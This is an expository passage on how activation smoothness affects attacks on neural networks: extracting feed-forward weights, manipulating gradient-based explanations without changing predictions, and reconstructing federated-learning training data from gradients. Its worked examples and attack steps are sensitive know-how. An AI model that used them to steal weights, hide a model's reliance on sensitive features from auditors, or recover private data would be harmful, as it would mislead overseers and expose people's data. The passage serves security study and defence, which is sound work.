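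Smooth activations stop this kind of attack, since there is no point at which a unit switches. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov call piecewise linearity the only assumption fundamental to their method. But a smooth unit also leaves a trace in the second derivatives. If every ReLU in the one-layer network becomes a smooth function $a$, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2F(x)=\sum_jv_j\,a''(z_j)\,w_jw_j^{\top}.$$

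For ReLU, all these terms are zero except at a kink, where a single term contributes. For GELU or SiLU, many terms contribute at once, but only the coefficients of the matrices $w_jw_j^{\top}$ change between inputs. An attacker can therefore measure the sum at many inputs and solve for the matrices. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses this structure to recover the directions of first-layer weights in trained GELU and SiLU blocks.

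Gated blocks allow another method. Let $g$ be the vector entering the activation $a$ and $u$ the vector it multiplies. If the block has no biases, reversing the input reverses both. GELU and SiLU satisfy $a(g)-a(-g)=g$, just as ReLU does, so adding the block's outputs for $x$ and $-x$ gives

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(a(g)\odot u-a(-g)\odot u\big)=W_{\text{down}}(g\odot u).$$

Adding the outputs at opposite inputs removes the activation and leaves a product of linear functions. Subtracting them gives a quantity that stays the same if the gate weights reverse sign. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* bases its attack on separating these two kinds of measurement.

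Both attacks require the attacker to choose the input to one isolated block and read its raw output. Someone who uses a language model through an ordinary interface can do neither. Smooth activations therefore remove the easiest way to extract the weights but do not make extraction impossible.

### The second derivative and attacks on explanations

A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to show the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel. Pixels with large partial derivatives appear important. An attacker may want to change this explanation without changing the prediction, for example to hide that a model relies on a sensitive feature.

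Because the explanation is a gradient, it jumps wherever the score has a kink. In the two-unit network, a small change in the input is enough to cause such a jump. At $(0.59,0.18)$, the output is 1.99 and the gradient is $(3,-1)$, so the second input seems to lower the output. At $(0.589,0.216)$, the output is still 1.99 but the gradient is $(5,3)$, so the second input seems to raise it.

Finding such a change by gradient descent is harder. To make the explanation match a target $m$, the attacker would minimise

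$$\|\nabla F(x+\delta)-m\|^2,$$

whose gradient with respect to $\delta$ is $2\,\nabla^2F(x+\delta)\,(\nabla F(x+\delta)-m)$. The second derivative $\nabla^2F$ is zero at almost every input, so this gradient is zero too, and the attack never moves. Using the gradient of the loss instead of a score does not solve the problem. Cross-entropy does have a second derivative inside a region, but it comes only from the curvature of softmax and contains nothing about units that are about to switch.

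Attackers get round this with a smooth surrogate, as BPDA does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, replaced ReLU with softplus to compute the perturbation, then applied it to the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, also used softplus, and made the explanations resemble a chosen target while keeping the network's output almost the same.

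The surrogate must not be too sharp. At $(0.59,0.18)$, the first unit's pre-activation is −0.05. With softplus of sharpness 20, raising the second input by 0.01 raises the partial derivative with respect to that input by about 0.3, so the attacker can work out which way to move. With sharpness 1,000, softplus is almost identical to ReLU and the second derivative is about $10^{-18}$, so the attacker again has no useful direction to follow.

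Defenders can use the same smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation with a softplus of low sharpness, which limits how fast the explanation can change as the input changes. For a single unit, this is the same as averaging the ReLU slope over logistic noise in the pre-activation, with a scale of one over the sharpness. The explanation is more stable, but it describes a smoothed network and no longer gives the exact gradient of the one in use. The vanishing second derivative made the manipulation harder to find with one method, but it was never a defence, because the jumps in the gradient still made the explanation fragile.

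### Recovering training data from gradients

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct the data from those gradients. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with a random image $x'$ and label $y'$ and adjust them to minimise

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y')-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)\|^2,$$

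where the second gradient is the one the participant sent. Their method requires a network that is twice differentiable, so they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid function in their residual network.

ReLU causes a different problem here than it does with explanations. The objective contains the derivative in $x'$ of a gradient in the weights, and this mixed derivative need not be zero. When a unit is on, the gradient for its weights is proportional to its input, so it changes as the input changes. The problem is that this gradient jumps to zero when the unit switches off.

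If the first unit of the two-unit network is used alone with the loss $2\max(0,x_1+2x_2-1)$, the private input $(0.7,0.3)$ gives a gradient of $(1.4,0.6)$ for the weights and 2 for the bias. An attacker who starts at $(0.3,0.2)$, where the unit is off, gets a gradient of zero and an objective of 6.32, and small moves change neither. The unit reaches its threshold at $(0.6,0.2)$, and just beyond that point the objective drops from 6.32 to 0.08, so the kink in the loss causes a jump in the value of the attacker's objective.

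In a wide network, some units are on from the start, so the attacker's search rarely stalls at every unit at once. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) reconstructed recognisable images from ReLU networks by optimisation. Jumps in the gradient make the search less reliable, but it can work even when the network is not twice differentiable.

For a single input, the attacker does not need to search at all. Dividing the gradient for the unit's weights by the gradient for its bias gives $(1.4,0.6)/2=(0.7,0.3)$, the private input. Participants usually send an average over a batch, which mixes the inputs together. If the first layer is fully connected, its weight gradient is

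$$G=DX,$$

where each row of $X$ is one input and $D$ has a row for each unit and a column for each input. (Averaging only multiplies $D$ by a constant.) An entry of $D$ is zero whenever the unit is off for that input, so ReLU typically sets about half of them to exactly zero.

With two inputs, a unit that is off for the first and on for the second reveals the second directly. SPEAR, an attack by Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), extends this to larger batches. For a batch of $b$ inputs, the attacker picks $b-1$ units at random, hoping they are all off for the same input $k$. If they are, their rows of $G$ contain only the other inputs. The attacker then finds a vector $q$ in the row space of $G$ that is perpendicular to all the chosen rows. In general, $q$ is then perpendicular to every input except $k$, and $Gq$ is proportional to column $k$ of $D$.

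The attacker can also use the zeros to check a guess, because a correct column is zero for every unit that is off for input $k$, while a wrong guess produces few zeros beyond the chosen rows. Once the attacker has all $b$ columns, they use the bias gradients to find the columns' scales, then solve a linear system to recover the inputs exactly, apart from rounding.

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the batch size $b$. If each unit is off for half of the inputs, a random choice of $b-1$ units is right for a given input once in $2^{b-1}$ attempts on average. That is 16 attempts for a batch of five and about 17 million for a batch of 25, which is roughly the largest size SPEAR handles. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces random guessing with techniques for learning sparse representations and reports handling batches about ten times as large.

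Smooth activations therefore help one kind of gradient inversion and hinder the other. They remove the jumps from the objective used in a search like that of Zhu and colleagues. But the slope of GELU or SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so $D$ loses the zeros that SPEAR needs for finding and checking its guesses.
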